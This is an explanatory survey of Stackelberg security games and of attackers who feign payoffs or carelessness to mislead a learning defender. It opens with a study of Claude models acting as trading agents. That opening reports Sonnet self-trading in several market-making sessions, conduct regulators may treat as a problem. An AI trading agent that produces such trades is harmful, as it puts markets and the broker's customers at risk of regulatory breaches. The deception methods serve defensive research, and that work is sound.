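Brokers have begun to let AI agents place and cancel orders for customers. Nandi and colleagues tested two of Anthropic's language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, in this role in 1,680 simulated sessions. The models received the order book once a minute for 12 minutes and had to either buy 40 lots cheaply or act as a market maker.

Neither model set off an alert for spoofing. Every alert came from a model trading with its own waiting order, which regulators may also treat as a problem because it creates a trade without a second party. Sonnet did this in 10 of 30 market-making sessions without controls or a reminder about proper conduct, and in 2 of 30 with a one-sentence reminder. Haiku rarely did it, and the reminder reduced its trading by about a fifth with no detectable benefit.

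The alerts stopped when checks rejected problem orders before they reached the market, but the checks also reduced Sonnet's trading as a market maker by about 15%. Of the 89 rejected orders, 63 broke a limit unrelated to self-trading, on the number of price levels at which an agent could have orders waiting. Only nine exceeded the limit on total volume.

The result does not conflict with Byrd's, because these models were not learning from their profits. They made about a dozen decisions in each session and started afresh in the next. Training a language model on trading profit would be much closer to Byrd's experiment.

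Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to design schedules that would profit from false orders without setting off an alert. It refused in all 240 rounds. These refusals offer a market little protection, since the random search had found such schedules without a language model.

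## Attackers who study a defender's patrol strategy

Designers of programs that schedule security patrols have to choose a model of attackers' behaviour before they have much data to test it on. Trading programs receive new data about other traders every second, but a patrol program may run for years without recording an attack. During that time, a would-be attacker can watch the patrols for weeks and strike once.

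Researchers treat this problem as a *Stackelberg security game*, with the defender as leader and the attacker as follower. The defender has more *targets* than guards and gives each target a *coverage probability* x, the chance that a guard is there. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching and then picks one target. The expected payoffs from an attack on that target are

- defender: x·R_d + (1 − x)·P_d
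- attacker: x·P_a + (1 − x)·R_a

Here R_d is the defender's reward for stopping the attack, and P_d is the defender's penalty for missing it. R_a is the attacker's reward for success, and P_a is the attacker's penalty for failure. All four can vary by target.

### One guard and two targets

Suppose one guard protects two targets, worth 5 and 4 to both sides. If the attacker strikes an unguarded target, the attacker gains the target's value and the defender loses the same amount. If the target is guarded, neither side gains or loses anything.

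A defender who assumes that attackers choose at random, and who guards the first target with probability p, expects to lose

½·5(1 − p) + ½·4p = 2.5 − 0.5p

The defender's expected loss is lowest, at 2, when p = 1, so the defender always guards the first target. After watching the guard, an attacker hits the second target and takes 4.

If the defender instead guards the first target with probability 5/9, an attack on the first target gains 5 × 4/9 on average and an attack on the second gains 4 × 5/9. Both equal 20/9, or about 2.22, so the defender loses that much on average whoever attacks, even if the attacker knows the probability exactly.

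With this maximin strategy, the defender does 0.22 worse per attack if attackers choose at random, but 1.78 better if they have studied the guard. The strategy is better on average if more than one attacker in nine has studied the guard.

This protection adds little to the defender's average loss here because the game is zero-sum. Even a defender who knew that the attacker followed quantal response with λ = 1 could reduce that loss by less than 0.01. A behaviour model can help more when the two sides value the targets differently.

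### The attacker models in deployed systems

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR in August 2007 to decide where to put vehicle checkpoints, and in November to assign dog patrols to terminals. Pita, Jain and colleagues explain in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* that an attacker could learn a fixed schedule and plan around it. ARMOR therefore randomises the schedule, but gives more weight to places where an attack would do more damage. It accounts for uncertainty about who the attacker is by assigning a probability to each of several types, which differ in capabilities and funds. It also assumes that every type observes the checkpoint policy and then chooses the best response to it without error.

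The Coast Guard's PROTECT system, in use in Boston since April 2011, assumes a quantal response attacker with λ = 1.5. With Boston's payoffs, an attacker with λ = 0.5 chooses almost at random, and one with λ = 4 nearly always picks the same target. The designers took 0.5 to 4 as the plausible range and chose the value whose plan had the best average result across it.

PROTECT's game was zero-sum, so a plan for a perfectly rational attacker would have been the maximin plan. The designers chose a quantal plan instead, accepting a weaker worst case in return for better results against the attackers they considered likely. The quantal plan also did better in simulations that included errors in carrying out the patrols, at every λ tested from 0 to 6. Under the maximin plan, several targets share the lowest payoff, so a missed patrol at any of them leaves a weak spot, while the quantal plan usually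 has only one such target.

The Coast Guard extended the system to New York in early 2012 and then to Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to The Maritime Executive's *USC Engineered AntiTerrorism System Deployed at Ports of Los Angeles*.

PAWS, which schedules wildlife rangers' patrols, originally used a variant of quantal response that fits separate behavioural weights to each recorded attack (Kar, Fang and colleagues, *A Game of Thrones*, 2015). Poachers strike often and leave snares behind, so rangers can collect data on many attacks, whereas airport police have few to learn from.

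The published evaluation of PROTECT relies on patrol records and on a Coast Guard team that played attackers linked to al-Qaeda, so it doesn't show how real attackers respond. The records show that before PROTECT, there were many patrols on one day of the week and few on another. Afterwards this pattern disappeared, and the mock attackers judged that the patrols had become a better deterrent. Crews also began to report illicit activity in the port, where there had been no documented reports before. *PROTECT* counts this as a success, but the crews had also received better patrol guidance, which may account for some of the reports.

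Some evidence suggests that real attackers study their targets. Police have arrested several people for plotting against the Los Angeles airport, and material found in Osama bin Laden's house in 2011 indicated that operatives had looked into the size and construction of oil tankers. This shows interest in targets, but not that anyone tried to learn a patrol schedule. Any attackers who watched the patrol boats and gave up would not appear in the patrol records.

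A defender could also try to mislead attackers who watch its patrols. In *When Can the Defender Effectively Deceive Attackers in Security Games?* (2022), Nguyen and Xu model a defender who can make the coverage of each target look somewhat higher or lower than it is. If attackers believe what they see, hiding a little coverage can help the defender more than having enough guards for every target, because it draws attacks towards a target where the defender can tolerate them. But the ability to deceive harms the defender when attackers work out how it would deceive them. They then stop trusting the coverage they observe, so the defender loses the benefit of publicly committing to a strategy.

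### When the attacker is indifferent

Suppose the second target in the example is worth 8 to the defender but still only 4 to the attacker. If the guard covers the first target 5/9 of the time, the attacker again expects 2.22 from either one. The defender loses 2.22 if the attacker picks the first target and 4.44 if the attacker picks the second. Models usually assume that an attacker who is indifferent between targets picks the one that is better for the defender. Under that assumption, 5/9 is the best plan against a perfectly rational attacker, with a predicted loss of 2.22. If the attacker is equally likely to pick either target, the average loss is 3.33.

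Rahman and colleagues prove a general version of this result. As λ grows, a quantal attacker stops choosing targets outside the tie, and the defender's payoff approaches the average of the tied targets instead of the best one. The seventeen-point gap in one of their simulated networks came from nine tied machines, whose payoffs to the defender ranged from −63 to −92.

Such ties are common because the best plan against a perfectly rational attacker often covers the most attractive targets until others become equally attractive. As with the 51% commitment in the earlier game, a tiny shift to break the tie is not enough, because a quantal attacker responds reliably only to a payoff difference of roughly 1/λ or more. The defender has to give something up to create a difference that large. In the example with λ = 1, the defender does best by guarding the first target about 45% of the time, and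 loses 2.99 on average.

Rahman and colleagues report that planning for a quantal attacker improved the defender's results by 46% to 175% across 25 payoff settings. The planner assumed λ = 2, while the attackers' true λ ranged from 0.5 to 50. These figures therefore measure the improvement when the planner has the wrong λ but the right kind of model.

The size of the gain also depends heavily on how the researchers scaled the payoffs. In their main test, on a 16-machine network, the defender gained 0.03 to 0.49 points on a payoff of about −77, or less than 1%. The 25 settings include the same capture and escape multipliers as that test, but the researchers rescaled the payoffs separately for each setting, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a real defender would gain.

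In a separate test, Rahman and colleagues kept the plan for λ = 2 fixed and tried it against 18 attackers, many of whom followed other decision rules. It beat the perfect-rationality plan against 12 of them, including those who broke ties in the way that hurt the defender most, and did about equally well against two. It lost by 0.12 to 0.24 points against the other four, who usually or always chose a single best target. This is reasonable evidence that the approach tolerates a wrong model of how attackers make mistakes. But each attacker acted only once, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not model learning.

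### Limiting the damage from mistakes

An algorithm called MATCH, which Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, introduced in 2012, does not try to predict the attacker's mistakes. Instead, it limits what they can cost the defender. If the attacker picks a target other than the best one, the defender's extra loss can be at most β times what the attacker gives up:

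(defender's planned payoff − defender's payoff at target i) ≤ β × (attacker's best payoff − attacker's payoff at target i)

The program finds the plan with the highest planned payoff that satisfies this condition for every target without full coverage. The plan has the same worst-case guarantee as maximin when β = 0, and becomes the plan for a perfectly rational attacker when β is very large. The table compares the four approaches in the example where the second target is worth 8 to the defender.

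| Plan | Time spent guarding the first target | Loss to a perfectly rational attacker | Loss to a quantal attacker (λ = 1) | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | 56% | 2.2 or 4.4 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| Quantal response (λ = 1) | 45% | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| MATCH (β = 1) | 45% | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Maximin | 38% | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

MATCH produces nearly the same plan as the quantal method without an estimate of λ. Maximin does about 0.1 worse against the quantal attacker but 0.5 better in the worst case. Despite MATCH's limit, an attacker willing to give up a lot can still do a lot of damage. The defender also has to know the attacker's payoffs to apply the limit.

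Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with the quantal method in an online game with eight gates and three guards. The 363 participants saw the payoffs and coverage probabilities, then chose a gate to attack. MATCH did significantly better in 44 of 104 payoff settings and significantly worse in 6, with no clear difference in the other 54.

The quantal model may have lost because it predicted people's choices badly. With λ fixed at 0.75, its predictions failed a standard test of fit in 83 of 100 settings. The researchers then re-estimated λ for each of 15 settings that MATCH had won. The estimates ranged from 0.01 to 1.39, so a value from one setting may be useless in another. MATCH still won in 8 of the 15 and lost in none.

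A year later, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, showed that the weakness lay in how the model measured utility. They kept the quantal formula but replaced the attacker's expected payoff with a weighted sum:

utility = w_1·(coverage probability) + w_2·(attacker's reward) + w_3·(attacker's penalty)

This model is called *subjective utility quantal response*, or SUQR. Fitting it to the choices of 33 people gave weights of −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. With these weights, adding ten percentage points of coverage to a target lowers the odds that people choose it over a target whose coverage stays the same by about 63%. SUQR's predictions passed the test of fit in 51% of settings, compared with 8% for ordinary quantal response.

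SUQR did significantly better than MATCH in 13 of 22 settings and significantly worse in one. Nguyen and colleagues also recruited 27 current and former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. Against these experts, SUQR beat the perfect-rationality plan in all 22 settings, significantly in 19, but it beat MATCH in only 6 and lost to it in 3. The experts were slightly more rational than the online workers, with an estimated λ of 0.91 rather than 0.77, but still far from perfectly rational.

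Part of SUQR's advantage came from the new utility formula rather than from predicting mistakes. When the researchers put the same formula into MATCH and tuned β, SUQR's lead narrowed to 5 settings to 3. In a larger game with 24 targets, SUQR beat the original MATCH by 8 settings to 3 with the old weights, and by 11 to 1 after the researchers refitted them. These results make a good case for modelling human error when the designer has data from similar people in a similar game. However, the plans in these experiments did not change in response to participants' choices.

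### Attackers who change from round to round

Kar and colleagues ran the same contest over five rounds. Participants played poachers who placed a snare in one of 25 cells of a park map, while nine rangers each guarded one cell. The map showed the animals and the coverage probabilities, but not where the rangers would be. The researchers recruited a new group for each behaviour model, and an average of 38 people per group completed all five rounds, which took about two weeks. The defender's program had no data before the first round, so every group faced the maximin plan. Before each later round, the program refitted its model and published a new plan.

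People's choice of target depended on whether their last attack had succeeded. After a success, 75% next attacked a target with similar coverage, animal density, penalty and distance, compared with 52% after a failure. SUQR and its variants have no term for this, because they are fitted to data on where people attacked but not on whether the attacks succeeded.

People who prefer lightly guarded cells succeed more often and may keep choosing such cells whatever happens, which could explain some of the difference. Participants also saw the new coverage probabilities before every round, so they did not need to infer anything from an earlier success. Their behaviour looks more like repeating what worked than working out the defender's model, but a fixed model can fail in either case.

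In the second round, the first to use models learned from data, every learned model except the researchers' own did significantly worse than keeping the maximin plan. On one map, the SUQR plan gave the defender an average payoff of −5.26, compared with −0.18 for maximin. More participants would not have solved this problem, because the data covered only people's responses to the coverage levels in the first plan, and the new plan used levels that nobody had faced.

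When the researchers fitted the original SUQR formula to the data, the weight on coverage came out positive, as if poachers were attracted to rangers. The poachers had in fact avoided the most heavily guarded cells but often attacked moderately guarded ones, and a formula that is linear in coverage couldn't represent both. Kar and colleagues proved that with a positive weight, the defender's best plan is a fixed patrol, which would leave some cells permanently unguarded. They corrected all the models by adding a curve for how people perceive probabilities, so the poor results in the second round came from models that already had this correction.

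Their own model, SHARP, adds a score for past results. For each kind of target, it computes

(successful attacks − failed attacks) / (successful attacks + failed attacks)

in each round and averages the result over the rounds so far. A high score makes similar targets more attractive in the model's next prediction. For combinations of features that nobody has faced yet, SHARP uses the scores of the five most similar ones. It also gives these scores little weight at first and more in later rounds. In one of the paper's examples, a perfect record of successful attacks roughly triples the odds that people choose a target over one whose utility has not changed.

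SHARP did best in every round, on two maps with animals in regular patterns and two with animals placed at random. Although SUQR was designed for a single encounter, it did better than the two variants designed for repeated ones. The variant used in the original PAWS came last on both maps where the team tested it. Even SUQR overtook maximin in total payoff on only one of these maps, and only after five rounds. On the other map, none of the older models overtook maximin.

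Abbasi, Sinha and colleagues (2015), in *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, also studied how past success or failure affects later attacks. They extended SUQR for a game about opportunistic crime, and the new version outperformed the original.

SHARP's advantage may be harder to obtain in a real park. Its schedule for trusting past results depends on knowing in advance how many rounds there will be, which rangers don't know. They may also have to repeat the damaging early rounds. Each round can last weeks or months, and Kar and colleagues point out that changes to a park can force the program to start learning again. They give the example of Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, which faced the construction of an oil refinery and the return of rhinos at the same time.

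## Attackers who fake their behaviour while the defender is learning

In Kar and colleagues' experiment, participants played poachers against a program that used their past attacks to plan the next patrols. Their attacks were pooled in one model, with dozens of people contributing for only five rounds, so no single participant could change its predictions much. A real poacher may return to the same park for years. If rangers refit their model to each season's snares, the poacher can influence where they patrol next, and can gain by setting some snares in otherwise poor locations.

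Attackers who fake their behaviour while the defender is learning are feigning. They give up more than a trader who places a false order on an exchange and cancels it, because they have to carry out a real attack on a worse target.

A defender can try to learn what attackers want, or how reliably they choose the best target. Attackers can fake either.

### Feigned payoffs

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 whenever an attack succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A, 1 from a successful attack on B and nothing from a failed attack. The defender does not know the attacker's payoffs, so it tries different plans and watches where the attacker strikes.

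An honest attacker strikes A if the guard is there less than 3/4 of the time, and B if the guard is there more. At exactly 3/4, attacking either target earns the attacker 3/4 on average (3 × 1/4 at A and 1 × 3/4 at B). From this switching point, the defender can work out that A is worth three times as much to the attacker as B. The defender's best plan is to guard A 3/4 of the time and B the other 1/4, or to guard A slightly less so that the attacker definitely strikes there. The attacker then gets 3/4 on average and the defender loses 1/4.

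Now suppose the attacker behaves as if A were worth only 1. It switches to B as soon as the guard spends more than half the time at A. The defender concludes that the targets are equally attractive and divides the guard's time evenly. The attacker then attacks A and gets 3/2, twice as much as before, and the defender loses 1/2.

The defender cannot detect the deception, because an attacker who really had the faked values would have acted the same way. The attacker loses nothing by continuing the deception after the learning phase, since A really is its best target when the guard divides its time evenly.

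The attacker loses by lying only when the defender tries a plan for which the true and false values lead to different targets. If the guard spends 60% of the time at A, the attacker has to strike B for 0.6 when A would have brought 1.2. It loses 0.6 in that trial and then gains 0.75 in every later round. Gan and colleagues leave losses during the learning phase out of their model because they expect the defender to learn quickly and then use the result for a long time. That seems fair in this example.

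### Why the best lie leads to maximin

An even split is also the defender's maximin strategy. Gan and colleagues prove that, whatever the attacker's true values, it can do no better than to lead the defender to a maximin strategy. The defender could have computed that strategy without observing any attacks, so it has learned nothing useful. If the maximin strategy guards every target some of the time and none all of the time, every optimal lie leads the defender to it. One such lie is to pretend that the game is zero-sum.

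*Imitative Attacker Deception in Stackelberg Security Games* (Nguyen and Xu, 2019) proves the same main result and illustrates it with three targets. If the attacker is honest, the defender guards each target a third of the time, the attacker strikes the third target, and both sides get 1/3 on average. If the attacker tells the lie that benefits it most, the defender guards the first target 2/3 of the time, the second 1/3 of the time and the third never. The attacker again strikes the third target and gets 1, while the defender gets 0. The attacker would get 2 from striking the first target unguarded, but no lie can make the defender leave it unguarded, because the defender has most to lose there and would always move some guard time back.

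The proof considers the plans that a defender could believe to be best. In such a plan, the target that the attacker strikes must be at least as good for the defender as every other guarded target, or the defender would rearrange its guards. The attacker wants as little coverage as possible at the target it strikes, which also makes the defender's payoff there as low as possible. But if that payoff fell below the maximin level, the payoffs at all the other guarded targets would be below that level too. The defender would then have guard time to spare, so the plan could not be best.

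A defender who believes the attacker's false payoffs still gets at least its maximin payoff. If the game really is zero-sum, the attacker gains nothing by lying, because the defender already gets only its maximin payoff against an honest attacker.

The theorem assumes the attacker can imitate any payoffs. In simulations with 50 targets, Gan and colleagues instead gave the defender a list of 100 possible attackers with random payoffs, and the real attacker could imitate only those on the list. A defender who assumed the attacker's behaviour was genuine lost very little. The losses became large when the list always included the zero-sum attacker, who simply wants to do as much harm as possible. That attacker is hard to leave off a list because it is a plausible opponent.

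Nguyen and Xu allowed false payoffs only within a range one or two units wide, in games where rewards ran from 1 to 10. The attacker still gained significantly and the defender lost, and both effects grew when the range was wider or the attacker could lie about more targets. So a small lie tailored to the game may do more harm than a choice of 100 ready-made lies.

### False payoffs in other games

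Outside security games, the follower's best lie doesn't always lead to maximin, and the follower can sometimes gain much more. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that amounts to dividing one unit of value. The leader decides what share to keep, and the follower either accepts the rest or takes an outside option that leaves the leader with nothing. If the outside option is worth 0.01, an honest follower gets 0.01 and the leader keeps 0.99. If the follower instead behaves as if the option were worth 0.99, it gets 0.99 and the leader keeps 0.01.

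Birmpas and colleagues show that if the leader learns only from the follower's choices, the follower can act as if it had different payoffs and bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least its maximin payoff. They also show that the best false payoffs can be computed efficiently, even in a large game.

In Nguyen and Xu's counterexample, a couple chooses between opera and basketball. Both want to go together, but the leader prefers opera and the follower prefers basketball. The leader would normally commit to opera. But if the follower acts as if it would go to basketball no matter what, the leader's best choice is basketball too. Nguyen and Xu point out that the lie works as a commitment by the follower, even though only the leader was supposed to commit. A pedestrian who pretends not to have noticed an approaching car uses much the same tactic.

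### Feigned carelessness

In *Partial Adversarial Behavior Deception in Security Games*, Nguyen, Sinha and He (2021) study attackers who fake how rational they are. The attackers all have the same payoffs, which the defender knows, but the defender does not know their λ. Some respond honestly with a fixed λ, while one is perfectly rational and controls a fixed share of the attacks. The defender fits a single λ to all the attacks together, since rangers, for example, usually cannot tell which poacher set a snare.

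In the learning phase, the defender uses several plans x¹, x² and so on, and counts the attacks z on each target i under each plan m. It then picks the λ that maximises

Σ_m Σ_i z_i^m · log q_i(x^m; λ)

where q_i is the quantal response probability of an attack on target i. This *maximum likelihood* estimate is the λ that makes the recorded attacks most probable. It is also the λ at which the model's average payoff for the attackers matches the average expected payoff of the targets they struck. Somebody who keeps striking poor targets therefore pulls the estimate down.

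In the planning phase, the defender computes the best plan for the fitted λ, and the rational attacker strikes the best target under that plan. To choose its lie, the attacker has to solve three optimisation problems, one inside another:

- The innermost problem is the defender's choice of a plan for a given λ.
- The middle one is the defender's choice of λ for a given set of attacks.
- The outer one is the attacker's own choice of where to strike during the learning phase, given what the defender will do with the data.

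The researchers' program, GAMBO, starts with one set of attacks and improves it step by step. At each step, it calculates how a small change in the attacks would alter λ, how that would alter the defender's plan, and how the new plan would alter the attacker's payoff. It can stop at a set of attacks that is better than similar sets but not the best overall, so the attacker might be able to do even more damage than GAMBO finds.

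The effect can be strong. For example, in the earlier game, the first target is worth 5 to both sides, and the second is worth 8 to the defender and 4 to the attacker. During the learning phase, the guard spends 4/9 of the time at the first target, so an attacker expects to gain 1 more by striking it than by striking the second. Honest attackers with λ = 1 carry out 70% of the attacks, and the rational attacker carries out the other 30%. The honest attackers strike the first target 73% of the time.

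| Rational attacker in the learning phase | Fitted λ | Time spent guarding the first target afterwards | Rational attacker's later payoff | Defender's average later loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always strikes the first target (honest) | 1.46 | 46% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Always strikes the second target (feigning) | 0.05 | 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 |

After the lie, the defender believes that attackers choose almost at random, so it always puts the guard at the target where it has more to lose. Every attacker then strikes the other target, so the honest attackers benefit from the lie as much as the liar does.

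The defender would have lost at most 3.1 by ignoring the data and playing maximin. An attacker who pretends to be careless can push the defender below the level that maximin guarantees, which faking payoffs cannot do, because a plan that assumes quantal response lacks that guarantee.

Nguyen, Sinha and He's main simulations used games with 40 targets. The defender tried five random plans, and the honest attackers struck 50 times under each. Each data point is an average over more than 3,000 games. The fitted λ rose with the rational attacker's share of the attacks when that attacker was honest, but was very small when it lied. Lying significantly raised the rational attacker's payoff and significantly lowered the defender's.

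The damage grew quickly as the liar's share of the attacks rose. It was also greater when the honest attackers' λ was near zero, because the data then contained less evidence of careful choice for the liar to cancel out.

Two of the model's assumptions favour the attacker. The liar knows exactly how many times the others strike each target, and only its payoff in the planning phase counts, so its losses from lying during the learning phase are ignored. In the small example, each lie lowers the attacker's payoff by 1 during the learning phase, and lying raises its payoff by 2.3 per attack in the planning phase. Lying is therefore worthwhile if the attacker makes at least about 0.43 planning-phase attacks for every lie. Knowing the other attackers' choices may not matter much either, because the liar in that example simply strikes the worse target, which any attacker could do.

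### When to stop pretending

Deceiving the defender is worthwhile only if the attacker can profit from it in a later round. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games*, analysed games of two or three rounds. The attacker has one of several sets of payoffs. The defender starts with a probability for each set and updates these probabilities after every attack. Both sides choose at the same time, and each expects the other to reason about all later rounds.

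In the last round, the attacker always strikes its best target, because no later patrol plan depends on that attack, so in a two-round game it can lie only in the first round. It lies most often when the defender is unsure of the attacker's payoffs, since a single attack barely changes the beliefs of a defender who is nearly certain. Attackers also lied more when there were more targets, and less when the defender had nearly enough guards to cover them all.

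With three rounds, attackers lied somewhat more in the first because they had longer to profit from the lie. Those who lied in the first round often lied again in the second. Those who were honest in the first round usually started lying in the second only if the defender had thought their true payoffs unlikely from the beginning, since there is little point in lying once the defender knows an attacker's payoffs.

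The defender's losses depended mainly on whether it expected deception. In 220 games with five targets and two possible sets of payoffs, a defender that assumed the attacker was honest lost a lot on average, and the attacker gained a lot. Both effects were far smaller when the defender expected lies.

The researchers also proved that lying can disappear in a very simple game with two targets, one guard and two possible sets of payoffs, where the defender publishes its plan in each round without randomising between plans. If all rewards are positive and all penalties negative, at least one equilibrium has an attacker who is honest in every round. Gan and colleagues' example also has two targets and one guard, but its defender follows a fixed learning rule that the attacker can exploit. In the researchers' game, how the defender responds to attacks is part of the equilibrium.

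Simple learning rules are easy to exploit because an attacker can calculate what the defender will do next. In *Morshed* (2020), a paper on protecting connected systems, the defender plans against the last N attacks, so an attacker who knows this picks the route used least in those attacks. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) constructs a repeating sequence of attacks against a defender who always picks the plan that would have done best so far. The sequence keeps the past results of two plans almost equal, so the defender repeatedly picks the wrong one, and its total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds even as it gathers more data.

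Followers that learn have the same weakness. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) describes a leader that uses its moves to steer what a follower learns about its own options, but does not claim that this benefits the leader in every game.

### Committing to a policy

Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to a *policy*, a rule that determines which plan it will use after each possible result of its learning. Under the naive policy of playing whatever plan looks best, the lie in the two-target example works because the attacker claims to be indifferent between A and B and is then free to strike A. Suppose the defender instead responds to that claim by guarding A 50% of the time and B only 49%. An attacker who really valued the targets equally would now strike B, so a liar must do the same to stay consistent. It then gets 0.51, less than the 0.75 it would have got by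 being honest.

The change has to depend on what the defender has learned. If the defender always took a percentage point off B, an attacker could pretend to value A enormously. The defender would then guard A almost all the time, and the attacker would strike B for a payoff of nearly 1, which is more than honesty would earn. The defender would lose 1 instead of 1/2.

If the attacker can only have the true values or the equal ones, a good policy is easy to find. The defender takes a point off B after learning that the values are equal, and a point off A after learning that A is worth three times as much. Both kinds of attacker then do best by being honest. The defender loses 0.26 to the first kind and 0.51 to the second, almost exactly what it would lose if nobody could lie.

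Gan and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that does this for any finite list of possible attackers. It maximises a policy's *efficiency*. For each attacker on the list, they divide the defender's payoff under the policy by what it would get if that attacker were honest, after shifting all payoffs so that none is negative. The policy's efficiency is the lowest of these ratios. They don't judge policies by the defender's lowest payoff, because no policy can beat maximin against a zero-sum attacker, so the naive policy would look as good as any other. The algorithm always finds a policy that makes honesty the best choice for every attacker on the list.

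In the simulations that included the zero-sum attacker, the best policy did far better than the naive one and sometimes prevented nearly all the losses that lying would have caused the defender.

When the defender cannot list the possible attackers, Gan and colleagues suggest a rule based on quantal response. The defender still plays the plan that looks best, but adjusts it slightly to favour one of the targets that the supposed attacker finds equally attractive. It picks this target at random, using the quantal response formula with its own payoffs, so that targets better for the defender are picked more often. Only an attacker that is lying cares which of these targets it strikes. In their simulations, this rule usually did better than the naive policy and worse than the best one. In the two-target example, with a rationality parameter of 10, the attacker's payoff from its best lie falls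 from 1.5 to about 1.15, but the defender's loss falls only from 0.5 to 0.45.

These policies work only if the attacker knows about them and believes the defender will stick to them. If the defender keeps the policy secret, attackers who are faking their behaviour have no reason to stop.

A commitment can also specify when the defender will use what it has learned. Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?*, discuss a classic result about a seller who repeatedly offers an item to the same buyer. If the buyer is patient and knows how the seller sets prices, the seller cannot earn more by learning than by charging the best single price every time, because the buyer would refuse high prices early on to get lower ones later.

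Albert and colleagues prove that pricing is an exception. In Stackelberg games with random follower payoffs, the probability that the leader can gain from learning approaches one as the number of possible followers grows, provided that no single action is always best for the leader. The result assumes a follower who is fully strategic and as patient as the leader. In their proof, the leader plays the same strategy in every round but the last, and changes it then only if all the follower's earlier choices fit a certain group of possible followers. To benefit from a lie, a follower would have to make inferior choices in all the earlier rounds for a gain in the last round alone.

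Gan and colleagues' model has the opposite proportions, with a short learning phase in which the liar loses nothing, followed by a long period of profit. That explains most of the difference between the two conclusions. But the leader can also gain only a limited amount from information it uses for just one round. In one of the paper's two-round examples, the best changing strategy earns the leader 5.38 per round, compared with 5.17 for the best fixed one, and part of that 4% gain comes from commitment rather than learning.

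It is also unclear how often the result applies to patrols. The proof requires a group of followers whose best responses differ from everyone else's. In security games, the defender's best plan often leaves attackers indifferent between several targets, so their choices may reveal less about them. Albert and colleagues cite earlier work showing that learning generally does not help a leader who cares only about the worst case.

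### Correcting a suspicious estimate

Butler, Nguyen and Sinha look for a defence against feigned carelessness in *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games* (2021). They show that a liar who makes a given share of the attacks can lead the defender to fit any λ within an interval. The interval runs from the λ the defender would fit if the liar always struck the least attractive target to the λ it would fit if the liar always struck the most attractive one. In the small example above, that is from 0.05 to 1.46.

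The liar's best choice within its interval never falls as the honest attackers' true λ rises. The defender can therefore find the smallest and largest true values that would have led a rational liar to produce the fitted λ, by repeatedly halving the search range. With few recorded attacks, chance can distort the result, so the program repeats the search for many simulated random draws and keeps an interval that covers all the answers. The defender then picks the plan that does best against a fully rational attacker combined with honest attackers whose λ is the least favourable in that interval.

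In the small example, a defender who sees λ = 0.05 and knows that 30% of the attacks were deceptive in this way can recover the honest attackers' λ of 1. The new plan guards the first target about 48% of the time, and the defender's average loss falls from 5.0 to 2.9.

In tests on more than 200 games per data point, this defence gave the defender a much higher payoff than trusting the data did. The defender's payoff fell steeply without the defence as the liar's share of the attacks grew, but far more gradually with it. The liar even did worse with a larger share, because the defender then planned mainly for a rational attacker.

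The defender in these tests knew how large the liar's share was, but rangers who cannot tell one poacher's snares from another's would have to guess it. If they suspect a liar who isn't there, they will mistake careless attackers for careful ones. In the small example, the correction would then raise the defender's loss from 2.8 to 3.2. It lowers the loss by about 2.1 if the liar exists, so it is worth making if the chance of such a liar is more than about one in six.

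The defence also assumes that the attacker expects a naive defender. Butler and colleagues justify this with evidence that people rarely reason more than a few steps ahead. An attacker who expects the correction could choose a different lie, and their tests do not include such an attacker.

### Costly lies and impatient attackers

Güçlü, Bose and Başar (2026), in *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design*, measure how the harm to a learning leader depends on how much the follower can lie. In their game, the follower incurs a penalty equal to a multiple of the square of its departure from its honest response, and a budget limits the expected total penalty. They prove that under any learning rule, the leader's total loss over T rounds can grow at least as fast as the larger of log T and the budget, up to a maximum proportional to T. A simple learning rule achieves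 this rate.

The leader's average loss per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on if the follower's total amount of lying is capped, but not if the follower can keep lying at the same rate forever. In one example, a small amount of lying helped the leader because it partly cancelled a bias in the leader's learning rule. These results come from a game in which payoffs vary smoothly with both sides' actions. Small lies may be more damaging in a security game, where a slight change in the data can switch an attack from one target to another.

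Lying also takes patience. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, assume that the attacker multiplies the value of each further round by a factor γ below 1. This factor may represent impatience or the chance that the attacker is still active in the next round. Their defender waits D rounds before acting on any attack. With payoffs between 0 and 1, everything the attacker could gain from a lie is then worth at most

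ε = γ^D / (1 − γ)

to it today. The attacker will never give up more than ε to mislead the defender, so every attack is on a target that is at most ε worse than the best one. The defender can then use a learning algorithm that tolerates errors of that size. For security games, the researchers designed such an algorithm, and the total loss caused by the attacker's patience grows only in proportion to the number of targets and to 1 / (1 − γ).

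The necessary delay depends heavily on γ. To bring ε down to about 0.05, the defender has to wait 50 rounds if γ is 0.9, but about 750 if γ is 0.99. If rangers publish a new plan every week, those delays are about one year and more than 14 years. A lone poacher who risks arrest on every trip may be impatient enough for a delay to work, but a criminal organisation that outlives its members probably isn't. Waiting also means planning with old data, which is a disadvantage if honest attackers change their habits in the meantime.

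## What a safety proof still guarantees after people adapt

Proofs that a system is safe around people often show that, if people behave according to a model P, the probability of harm is at most ε. When people adapt to the system, their behaviour no longer matches P. The theorem is still true, but it gives engineers no proven limit on the probability of harm unless they can also show how far people's behaviour has moved from P.

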